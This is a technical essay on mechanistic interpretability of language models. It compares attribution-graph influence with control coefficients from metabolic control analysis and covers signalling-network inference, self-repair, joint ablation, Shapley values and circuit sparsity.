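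A node's influence on the score is also the probability that a random walk passes through that node. The walk starts at the score and steps backwards through the graph, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share. Influence therefore can't be negative or greater than 1.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use influence to decide which parts of a graph to display. They rank the nodes by their influence on the likely output tokens and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for about 80 percent of the total. They then prune the remaining edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about one node in 10 and one edge in 500.

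### What is lost without signs

Influence no longer equals control when some edges are negative. In the earlier variant with a score of -A + 2B = 4, the control coefficients are 0.5 and 1.5, but the influence of both features stays at 0.75 because the absolute values of the edges are unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that does not give the correct control coefficients either.

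| Calculation for the score -A + 2B | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Control coefficient | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Influence, using absolute values | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Influence, with negative edges set to zero | 0.67 | 1 |

Discarding signs hides that A's two paths to the score work against each other. The direct path lowers the score by 2 and the path through B raises it by 4, for a net contribution of 2, but the influence matrix adds their absolute values. It also divides by the score's total absolute input, which is 8, instead of the score itself, which is 4. As a result, it gives B's share as three-quarters, although B's contribution of 6 is one and a half times the score.

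Influence can even reverse the ranking of features. If the score is -2A + 2B, A's direct path contributes -4 and its path through B contributes 4. These cancel, so A's control coefficient is 0, and the score stays at 2 when A is removed entirely. Removing B lowers the score from 2 to -4, yet B's influence is only 0.6, while A's is 0.8.

Keeping the signs and dividing each edge by the signed sum of its target's inputs solves the problem. The same matrix formula then gives the correct control coefficients in all three versions of the circuit. But the shares can no longer be read as probabilities, and they become very large when a feature's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel.

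Absolute values are a reasonable choice for pruning, since a graph that omitted strong suppressors would be misleading. Feature A in the last example may also be worth displaying, because it has two large effects that happen to cancel on this prompt. But influence shouldn't be reported as a feature's share of responsibility for the score.

*A Path Already Walked* recommends that researchers either state how they convert signed effects into unsigned ones or separate them into positive and negative graphs. But separating the edges is not enough to recover total effects. A feature that suppresses a suppressor raises the score through two negative edges, and a path with one positive and one negative edge would not appear in full in either graph.

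### Why the connectivity theorem does not carry over

The connectivity theorem concerns a disturbance to a metabolite rather than to an enzyme. Suppose an experimenter adds a little of the intermediate to the two-enzyme pathway and changes nothing else. Reaction 1 slows down and reaction 2 speeds up, which gradually uses up the extra intermediate. Because the enzyme amounts are unchanged, a stable pathway returns to its original steady state, so the disturbance has no lasting effect on the flux.

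The same reasoning gives a version of the theorem for concentrations. Multiplying each enzyme's control over the intermediate by its elasticity to the intermediate gives products that add up to -1. In the example, the products are 2/3 × (-0.5) = -1/3 and -2/3 × 1 = -2/3, so the responses of the two reactions together exactly undo the disturbance.

Nothing undoes a disturbance to a feature. If a researcher raises A's activation by one percent, the change simply travels on to B and the score. The chain rule then takes the place of the connectivity theorem, and the two equations have the same left-hand side:

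Metabolite: sum of (control coefficient × elasticity) over the reactions it affects = 0

Feature: sum of (control coefficient × local sensitivity) over the nodes it affects = the feature's own control coefficient

In the second equation, the score counts as one of the affected nodes, and its control coefficient is 1. For A in the original circuit, the sum is 0.75 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/4 = 0.75.

Unlike the connectivity theorem, the chain rule also gives enough equations to find every coefficient without a sum rule. An unbranched pathway with ten enzymes has nine intermediates and therefore nine connectivity equations, so the tenth equation has to come from the summation theorem. The chain rule gives one equation for every feature, so one can start at the score and work backwards, finding each coefficient from those already known.

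### Signalling cascades

Signalling cascades are a closer biological match for feature circuits than metabolic pathways are. In a cascade, a signal such as a growth factor activates one protein, which activates a second, which activates a third. Each protein acts as a catalyst when it activates the next, so it isn't used up. Similarly, any number of later features can read a feature's output without depleting it.

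Each level of a cascade has a local response coefficient, the percentage change in its activity per one percent change in the activity of the level before it. *Dose Response Relationship in Anti-Stress Gene Regulatory Networks* compares response coefficients to the gain of an electronic amplifier and calls a response ultrasensitive if its coefficient is above 1. In a cascade without feedback, the last level's response to the signal is the product of the local responses. With local responses of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, a one percent increase in the signal raises the last protein's activity by 1.5 percent.

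A chain of features follows the same rule. Each local response is 1 if the features are linear and have no other inputs, so a one percent change passes through unchanged. Thresholds can make the response ultrasensitive, as in the earlier example with a control coefficient of 11.

In real cascades, however, each level can also affect the one before it, even without a separate feedback mechanism. Ventura, Sepulchre and Merajver (2008) showed this mathematically in *A Hidden Feedback in Signaling Cascades Is Revealed*. An activated protein has to bind to its target to activate it, and while bound it is protected from the enzyme that would switch it off. As more of the target is activated, less unactivated target remains to provide this protection, so the enzyme switches the earlier protein off faster.

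In their model, a disturbance in the middle of a cascade therefore spreads in both directions, whereas in a forward pass it spreads only to later layers.

### Recovering direct effects from total effects

Biologists studying signalling could usually observe total effects but not direct ones, so they have had to infer the direct effects. Sontag explains in *Network reconstruction based on quasi-steady state data* (2007) that a change to one gene or protein can spread rapidly through the whole network, which makes its direct effects hard to distinguish from its indirect ones. Modular response analysis, which Boris Kholodenko and colleagues introduced in 2002, recovers the direct effects from a series of such changes. It grew out of metabolic control analysis but does not require knowledge of the individual reactions.

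The experimenter perturbs each node of the network in turn, waits for a new steady state and measures the percentage change at every node. Each perturbation must act directly on only one node. If the perturbation acted on node k, any other node i can have changed only because the nodes that affect it changed:

R_ik = sum of r_ij × R_jk over all nodes j other than i

R_ik is the measured change in node i, and r_ij is the unknown direct effect of node j on node i. In a network of N nodes, each node has N - 1 unknown direct effects and N - 1 equations from which to find them.

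The two-feature circuit can show how this works if we pretend not to know its connections. Raising A's gain by one percent raises B by 0.67 percent and the score by 0.75 percent. Raising B's gain by one percent also raises the score by 0.75 percent but leaves A unchanged. From these measurements alone, A and B look equally important to the score. The equations for their direct effects are

Perturbing A: r_A × 1 + r_B × 0.67 = 0.75

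Perturbing B: r_A × 0 + r_B × 1 = 0.75

The second equation gives r_B = 0.75, and the first then gives r_A = 0.25. These are the shares in the bottom row of W.

Jimenez-Dominguez, Ravel and colleagues (2021), in *An R package for generic modular response analysis*, write the solution for the whole network as

r = -[diag(R^-1)]^-1 R^-1

where diag keeps only the diagonal entries of a matrix and r_ii is set to -1. Circuit tracing inverts a matrix of direct effects to get total effects, and modular response analysis inverts a matrix of total effects to get direct ones. Once r is known, it can also be used to predict the result of several perturbations at once, as long as the effects are small enough to add.

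The experimenter doesn't need to know how strong each perturbation was. Kholodenko and Sontag show in *Determination of Functional Network Structure from Local Parameter Dependence Data* that the strength cancels, because doubling it doubles both sides of the equation. This matters in biology, where a drug may reduce a protein's activity by an unknown amount. But steady-state data reveal only the relative strengths of the effects on a node, not how quickly the node responds.

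Santos, Verveer and Bastiaens applied the method to PC12 cells, which multiply when exposed to one growth factor (EGF) but turn into a specialised cell type when exposed to another (NGF). Both factors act through the same cascade of three proteins, RAF, MEK and ERK. The team reduced the amount of each protein in turn and calculated the direct effects. Kholodenko (2007) reports in *Untangling the signalling wires* that the feedback from ERK to RAF was negative with EGF and strongly positive with NGF.

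The researchers then tested whether this difference mattered. When they activated another protein, PKC, along with EGF, the feedback became positive and the cells specialised. When they blocked PKC, cells exposed to NGF multiplied instead. This is good evidence that the calculated connections were meaningful, although Kholodenko cautions that a connection found this way need not be physically direct, since it can run through unmeasured proteins.

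### When a language model would need this method

Researchers with access to a model's weights can compute direct effects, so they have less need to infer them. For transcoder features with frozen attention, modular response analysis would only return the edges already in the attribution graph.

This approach could be more informative in the original model, where attention patterns and normalisation factors can respond. A researcher could slightly change the gain of one feature at a time, record the changes in all the others and solve for the direct effects. Any difference between these effects and the graph's edges would indicate what the graph had missed, such as a feature that changes where an attention head attends. As in cells, some apparent direct effects could run through unmeasured parts, including the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reconstruct.

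The number of perturbations would be manageable for short prompts. With the largest transcoder for their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found an average of 88 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt would need about 880 perturbations. Mekedem, Ravel and Colinge (2022) applied the method to a biological network of similar size, with almost 1,000 components, in *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems*.

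Modular response analysis could also be applied to groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues often group features with similar roles by hand, and the method can treat each group as one node. In the simplest version, however, a single quantity has to carry all of the group's effects on the rest of the network. A group of Texas features would not meet this condition if some promoted "Austin" and others "Houston", because the group's effect would depend on which members were most active.

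In biology, the method requires a steady state, and Sontag notes that some applications have not respected this requirement. The difficulty is less serious in a language model because a forward pass has no settling period.

The other is measurement noise. Thomaseth, Fey and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of measurement noise, experimental design, and estimation methods*, simulated two well-known signalling networks with realistic noise. The total effects varied about as much as the original measurements, but solving for the direct effects produced many extreme outliers. Thomaseth and colleagues therefore recommend large perturbations, even though these make the linear equations less accurate. Repeated runs of a language model differ by little more than rounding error, so small perturbations should work better there.

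The method can also help when a network's details are already known. *From reaction networks to information flow* (2011) notes that tracking how information moves through a signalling network is often hard even when its biochemistry is known. The same is true of language models, whose weights are fully available but difficult to interpret.

### Testing influence against interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence on the output predicts the effect of intervening on the model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Influence predicted this change better than the feature's direct edge to the output did, so including the paths through other features improves the prediction. Both measures predicted the change better than the size of the feature's activation did.

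They also compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect that ablating it had on their activations. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two measures gave identical rankings. Relatively few pairs of features had a strong influence and no effect, or a weak influence and a large effect.

This is fairly strong support for using influence to rank features, but the test has limits. A rank correlation tests the order of the effects but not their sizes. Because influence is unsigned, the researchers took the absolute value of each ablation effect, so the result doesn't show whether signed coefficients would predict better. They also kept attention patterns fixed during the ablations, so the test couldn't detect one of the main ways the graph could be wrong.

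Some of the agreement is also nearly guaranteed because, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on another feature depends on the same fixed weights used to calculate the edge in the graph. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the real test is whether C and the word respond as predicted.

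In a broader test, mentioned earlier, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both their frozen model and the original. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction) and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4 (0 is a perfect match).

Judging by these two numbers, the error one layer later seems to have been mostly in direction rather than size. A cosine similarity of 0.8 implies a squared error of at least 1 - 0.8² = 0.36 relative to the squared size of the true response, even when the predicted size is ideal. The observed error was only slightly higher.

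The errors compounded over later layers. Larger transcoders did worse on size and perhaps slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the model's normal activations more accurately. A transcoder can therefore get better at describing what a model does on a prompt without getting better at predicting how the model responds to a change. Control coefficients calculated from an attribution graph are probably less reliable for early features, whose effects pass through many layers, than for features near the output.

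## Redundancy, compensation and large interventions

A control coefficient describes the effect of a one percent change in a feature. Researchers usually remove a feature altogether, and they often want to know what happens when several are removed at once. In the two-feature circuit, the coefficients predict each single removal correctly but not the joint one. The circuit's score is

M = 2g_A + 2g_B + 4g_A g_B

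which is 8 at the normal gains of 1. Removing either feature costs 6 points, exactly as its coefficient of 0.75 predicts, because the score is a straight-line function of each gain on its own. The two losses add up to 12, but removing both features costs only 8. The overlap of 4 is the strength of the path that runs through both features, which either removal is enough to break.

Backup features cause a different error. Suppose that A and B each supply 8 points, but the score can't rise above 8. Removing either feature leaves the score at 8 because the other is enough, and a one percent change in either has no effect. Both coefficients are therefore 0, although removing both features lowers the score from 8 to 0.

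A backup can also stay inactive until the main component weakens. Suppose that A normally supplies all 8 points, and B switches on only when A falls below half its usual activity, after which it supplies whatever A does not. A one percent cut in A now lowers the score by one percent, so A's coefficient is 1. This predicts a loss of 8 points from removing A, but the actual loss is 0 because B takes over. B's coefficient is 0 because B is inactive on the intact prompt.

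| Circuit | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature circuit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Two suppliers, score capped at 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B switches on when A is low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

### Self-repair in heads and layers

In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, the backup heads described earlier compensate when the three "name mover" heads that copy the correct name to the output are knocked out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which mapped this circuit, found that knocking out all three lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. Heads that normally suppress the correct name also did so less strongly.

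Other measurements of the same three heads give different losses. Gong and colleagues found a loss of about a tenth. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for interpretability experiments, replaced the heads' outputs with averages, and the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Yet these three heads had the strongest effects in favour of the right answer when the same paper patched heads one at a time, using a corrupted prompt. The size of the loss evidently depends on the prompts and the replacement values, but any loss is small in all three studies.

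In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with its total effect, which is how far that logit fell. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, since the replacement should also disrupt later layers that depend on the original output.

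In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also compensated by lowering the logit of the most likely token less than they normally do. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The pattern was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

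Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including 1 million tokens for Pythia-1B. They measured self-repair as the head's direct effect on the correct token's logit minus the drop in that logit after the ablation. For example, if removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

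One cause was normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so the rescaling step enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. Rescaling enlarged the remaining components on 91 percent of those tokens when the head's activity was replaced with activity from other text, and on all of them when it was set to zero. Across many layers, normalisation made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide.

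The other cause is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 point to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the most active of them compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. However, the neurons involved differed between prompts.

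Control coefficients measure total effects, so they already account for much of this self-repair. In the anti-erasure example, scaling the head down by one percent lowers the logit by 0.003, which correctly implies a loss of 0.3 from removing it. A coefficient calculated with live normalisation also includes the rescaling, at least for small changes. Coefficients mispredict the effect of a large change when later components respond to it differently than to a small one, as the backup that switches on late does.

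These studies mostly compared full ablations with direct effects, so they don't show how much self-repair a gradient would miss. McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation as approximately linear, meaning that across prompts, layers with larger direct effects received proportionally more compensation. This doesn't show how compensation changes as one layer is gradually turned down on a single prompt.

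### Compensation without damage

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, turned layers down gradually after noticing that adjacent layers partly cancel each other even in intact models. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2. Layers further apart don't oppose each other on average.

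To test whether one layer responded to the other, they multiplied a layer's output by factors from 0 to 2. The next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly with the factor. When the factor was 0, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, partly replacing it. This effect was strongest in early layers.

A linear response is encouraging because a small change would then reveal most of the compensation. But cosine similarity measures only direction, and the experiment followed the response for just one layer. The correction also began to weaken when the earlier layer's output was more than twice its normal size.

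Patrawala and colleagues then used the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input to find which directions the layer corrected. Many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output had a value near -1, meaning the next layer removed the contribution. Another group had values around 0.5, so the next layer strengthened those contributions by about half.

They suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would keep only "million". They did not test this explanation or identify the features involved. If it is right, some features have large direct effects on the next layer but almost no total effect on the answer.

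There is less evidence about features. McGrath and colleagues asked in 2023 whether features show a Hydra effect, and the question remains largely open. Ablating the French-language features described earlier together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which is what we would expect if they back each other up, but a saturated response later in the model could produce the same result.

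*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tested whether features combine in ways that a sparse autoencoder's weighted sum cannot represent. Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the autoencoder's errors from its features. This reduced the error by about 23 percent, but only 4.5 percent of that improvement came from terms that multiply pairs of features, and the rest came from linear terms.

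Claflin also manipulated a unit built from these pair terms and found that it affected formal and emotional words non-additively (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because Claflin had picked the most responsive of 7,500 units. The experiment also concerns how features combine in the intact model, so it does not show that one feature compensates for the loss of another.

### Large changes in enzyme amounts

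Biologists have a better idea of what to expect from large changes. The review *Intelligent host engineering for metabolic flux optimisation in biotechnology* describes the usual curve of flux against enzyme activity as similar to a rectangular hyperbola, steep at first and then increasingly flat. In the resistor model of a pathway, the curve is exactly a hyperbola, so one control coefficient determines the whole curve.

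Suppose the amount of an enzyme with coefficient C changes by a factor r. The enzyme's share of the total resistance was C, and its resistance is now 1/r times as large. The flux therefore changes by the factor

f = 1 / (1 - C × (r - 1)/r)

J. Rankin Small and Kacser published this formula in their 1993 extension of control analysis to large changes. Doubling an enzyme with a coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the flux by 1/(1 - 0.25), or 1.33, which matches the earlier calculation from resistances. Halving one with a coefficient of 0.05 gives the 4.8 percent loss from the genetic dominance example. As r approaches 0, the flux does too, even if the coefficient is small.

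When several enzymes change at once, their terms add up inside the denominator:

f = 1 / (1 - sum of C_i × (r_i - 1)/r_i)

If five enzymes each have a coefficient of 0.1, a tenfold increase in any one raises the flux by about 10 percent, and the five separate gains sum to about 49 percent. Raising all five together increases the flux by 82 percent, because each increase leaves the other enzymes with a larger share of the remaining resistance.

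Niederberger and colleagues observed this pattern in the five yeast enzymes that make tryptophan. Besides reducing the number of gene copies, they gave cells many extra copies. Extra copies of a single gene had little effect on the flux, but extra copies of all five raised it substantially, by more than the sum of the separate effects. Testing the enzymes only one at a time would have made it seem that extra enzyme could hardly speed up the pathway.

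Joint increases are also more than additive in the two-feature circuit. Doubling either gain alone raises the score by 6, while doubling both raises it by 16. The circuit's response to a change in one feature is a straight line, but in a language model, thresholds and saturation can give the response to a large change almost any shape. A feature's coefficient is therefore not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

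A practical alternative is to check the predictions against a few large interventions. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) multiplied all the gradient-based estimates by a single constant fitted to such measurements. In one experiment with large interventions, this raised the share of variance explained in new interventions from 0.818 to 0.960. The method works when the estimates are all wrong by a similar factor, but it can't correct an estimate of zero for a backup, because scaling leaves it at zero.

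### Joint ablation and epistasis

Geneticists have long studied genetic backups by deleting genes in pairs. They call it epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on another. An extreme case is synthetic lethality, in which cells survive losing either of two genes but not both.

Joint ablation applies the same test to a model. The interaction term, which is the joint loss minus the sum of the two separate losses, is -4 for the two-feature circuit and +8 for the pair with a capped score.

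Erramilli measured interactions among three groups of heads in the indirect-object circuit: the three name movers, eight backup heads and two heads that oppose the correct name. On one prompt template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

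The interaction between the name movers and the opposing heads was even larger. Across eight types of prompt, removing the opposing heads raised the logit difference by 2.270 on average, while removing the name movers lowered it by 0.304. If these effects were additive, removing both would have raised it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136. The interaction is the difference, 1.830.

Unlike backups, the opposing heads suppress the signal that the name movers write, so they have little to suppress once the name movers are removed. The path from the name movers through the opposing heads to the score is therefore negative. In a circuit where paths add up, the interaction term is minus the combined strength of the paths through both components. A negative path thus gives a positive interaction, as a pair of backups does, so we can't tell from the sign alone which of the two is present.

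Erramilli then tested which interactions helped predict the effects of removing new combinations of heads. A model that only added up the three groups' effects explained 75 percent of the variance. Including the interaction between name movers and backups raised this to 77 percent, while including the one between name movers and opposing heads raised it to 89 percent. Backup behaviour was clear when whole groups were removed, but it mattered less for these mixed combinations, even though the sample was weighted towards cases where most of the name movers were removed.

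Pairwise interactions did not explain the whole effect either. Removing all three groups of heads at once left an unexplained effect of 0.319 when their outputs were replaced with averages, and 0.601 when they were replaced with zeros. But in a test of refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, a calibrated additive model explained 98 percent of the variance, and adding pair terms made no detectable difference. Interactions are therefore worth measuring only where an additive model fails on new interventions.

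The size of an interaction also depends on how researchers expect independent effects to combine. Geneticists often expect the effects of independent mutations on growth to multiply. By that standard, the two-feature circuit shows almost no interaction. Removing either feature leaves a quarter of the score, so removing both should leave a sixteenth, or 0.5 points, and it actually leaves 0. The choice of behaviour score matters too. Independent effects that add on a logit difference multiply the odds, so switching from logits to probabilities can change which features appear to interact.

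The main obstacle to joint ablation is the number of pairs to test. At the earlier estimate of 880 active features, a ten-token prompt has 386,760 pairs. If only a few interactions are large, researchers can change many components in each run and solve for the individual effects. Erramilli tested this on an artificial system of 64 components with 2,080 possible single and pair effects, only four of them nonzero. Between 64 and 72 runs were enough to recover those four, whereas testing every pair would take 2,016. Researchers don't know in advance whether the interactions among a model's features are this sparse.

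### Second-order gradients

Second derivatives can be used to find interactions with less computation. In the two-feature circuit, the mixed second derivative of the score with respect to the two gains is 4, the strength of the shared path. A Hessian-vector product, which needs roughly one extra backward pass, gives a feature's second derivatives with all other features at once. Covering all the pairs on the ten-token prompt would therefore take 880 of these products.

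In Erramilli's artificial system, an ordinary gradient and 12 to 24 such products were enough for accurate predictions. However, the system's response was exactly quadratic, so its local curvature also determined the effects of large changes, which is not guaranteed in a real model.

Second derivatives can reveal backups that respond gradually. Suppose that B supplies, in proportion, whatever A is missing:

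M = 8g_A + 8g_B × (1 - g_A)

At the normal gains, both control coefficients are 0, but the second derivative is -8, which correctly predicts that removing both features would lower the score by 8 points. If the score is instead capped at 8 and each feature can supply all 8 points, the score is flat near the normal gains. All the derivatives are then zero, and only a large intervention can reveal that the score depends on the features.

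### Shapley values

Shapley values give each feature a single number and divide overlapping effects among the features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the 1950s as a fair way to share what a group of players earns together. To apply them to features, one removes the features one at a time in some order and records how much the score drops at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average drop when it is removed, taken over all possible orders.

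In the two-feature circuit, removing A lowers the score by 6 if A is removed first and by 2 if B is removed first. A's Shapley value is the average, 4. B's is also 4, and the two sum to the full score of 8. When a circuit's score is a sum over paths, Shapley values divide each path's contribution equally among the features on it, so A gets the 2 points from its own path and half of the 4 points from the shared one. Control coefficients instead credit both features with the whole shared path.

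Shapley values also detect backups. In the circuit with the capped score, removing A lowers the score by 0 if A is removed first and by 8 if it is removed second, so its Shapley value is again 4. But both features have the same values as in the two-feature circuit, where each is individually important, so a researcher who saw only the Shapley values could not tell the two circuits apart.

Neuroscientists developed multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to estimate how much each brain region contributes to a function from the effects of many combinations of lesions. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative MLPs, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. The model normally uses two experts per layer for each token. Testing every order in which the 256 experts could be removed is impossible, so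 the team sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one A100 GPU.

Removing one expert in the first layer reduced average accuracy, normally 87.8 percent, by 16 percent, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. On a separate set of school maths problems, removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14 percent, and removing the 40 that contributed most lowered it to zero.

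The values therefore identified experts that mattered for a related task, and the modest loss from removing 70 experts suggests some redundancy. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot show which experts duplicate each other. Their method can also estimate pairwise interactions, but they did not estimate these for Mixtral.

Unlike gradients, Shapley values work with any score. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) makes this point in a study of how attention heads contribute to grammar, with examples such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and the ungrammatical "Many girls insulted herself". With Shapley values, the score can be the proportion of correct answers, which has no useful gradient.

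A serious drawback of Shapley values is that the calculation tests each part with, on average, half of the other parts missing. Rushing and Nanda warn that even ordinary ablations can put a model into states that no input would produce, where its behaviour is hard to interpret. A Shapley value may therefore reflect how a badly damaged model behaves more than how the intact one does.

In simple circuits, a gradient calculation gives the Shapley values with far fewer runs. The method applies the idea of integrated gradients to gains: it sets all the gains to a common value t, raises t from 0 to 1 and averages each feature's gradient over that range. In the two-feature circuit, A's gradient is 2 + 4t, which averages 4. With the capped score, the gradient is 8 until t reaches one half and 0 afterwards, which also averages 4. In a real model, the results may differ from the Shapley values, and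 a low value of t still weakens every feature at once.

The table compares the methods on the two circuits and lists the compute each needs for a prompt with 880 features. The compute figures are based on 1,000 sampled orders for the Shapley values and ten steps for the averaged gradient.

| Method | Cost for 880 features | Two-feature circuit | Capped backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (unscaled control coefficients) | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
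| Single ablation | 880 runs | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient averaged over gains | 10 forward and 10 backward passes | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Second derivatives, predicted interaction | 880 Hessian-vector products | -4 | 0 |
| Joint ablation of every pair | 386,760 runs, plus the single ablations | -4 | +8 |
| Sampled Shapley values | up to 880,000 runs | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

Joint ablation is the only method in the table that distinguishes the two circuits and correctly measures the dependence in both. It becomes practical when researchers test groups instead of individual features. Testing every combination of Erramilli's three groups of heads takes seven ablations, whereas testing every combination of the thirteen individual heads would take 8,191. Grouping features with similar roles should catch many backups, because a feature that can replace another probably has a similar effect on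 the output. This grouping would miss a backup that is inactive on the intact prompt, unless the researcher also looks for features that become active after an ablation.

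## How widely influence is spread, and how the choice of features changes the answer

Joint ablation is practical when a behaviour depends on a manageable number of features. A ten-token prompt may have about 880 active features, but many have almost no effect on the answer. Several teams have measured how few parts a circuit needs to account for most of a behaviour. Their results range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands, largely because they counted different kinds of parts and measured different behaviours.

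### Pruned graphs and small circuits

Ameisen and colleagues took the attribution graph for one prompt, on which the model had to finish an acronym, and pruned it to four sizes. They scored each version by how much of the input to its most influential nodes came from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or removed nodes. This score, which they call completeness, differs from the completeness test for circuits described earlier.

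| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by about 0.0004 per node removed, while pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by about 0.0043 per node, roughly ten times as much. Influence is therefore concentrated in a few dozen nodes, but it tails off gradually, so there is no obvious place to stop pruning.

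An attribution graph covers only one prompt. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits that work across many prompts. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where the model must choose between "has" and "have" after a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars". On average over four sentence types, fewer than 100 nodes (sparse-autoencoder features and error nodes) explained most of the model's performance. Explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 of them. Ablating a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance, whereas the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

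Individual results vary a lot around these averages. For sentences with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like", the team examined an 86-node circuit with a faithfulness of only 0.21. They measured faithfulness from layer 2 onwards, because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences.

Counting each error node as one node also makes the feature circuits look smaller than they are, since each is a whole vector. The autoencoders' errors accounted for only 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the model's activity, yet the circuits performed much worse when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of the activity and still miss a part that has a lot of control over the behaviour.

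### Circuits made of neurons

The poor result for neurons depended partly on what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used the term for any single coordinate of the vectors inside the model, including the coordinates of an MLP's output. That output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each hidden unit in the MLP, each multiplied by its unit's activation. Because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, a single hidden unit is more likely to serve a single purpose than a single output coordinate is.

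*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B with hidden units as the neurons. The circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. When the team chose the nodes by integrated gradients, the circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Choosing them by relevance coefficients instead closed the gap, and about 200 neurons then gave near-perfect faithfulness. The model has more than 450,000 neurons at every token.

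The relevance coefficients in this study are not control coefficients. Where the MLP multiplies two signals, the method halves the gradient through each so that the total credit stays constant from layer to layer. This affects only the choice of neurons, because the team tested the finished circuits by ablation in the original model.

The connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 percent. A circuit with few enough nodes to list can therefore still have far too many connections to read.

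The team also repeated the Dallas case study on the chat version of the model. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found with transcoder features. Changing a group's activity altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". On a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that some neurons have a lot of control, but the readable circuit leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons that the method found.

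In a very small model, researchers can estimate the importance of individual connections directly. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats from roughly 3.3.

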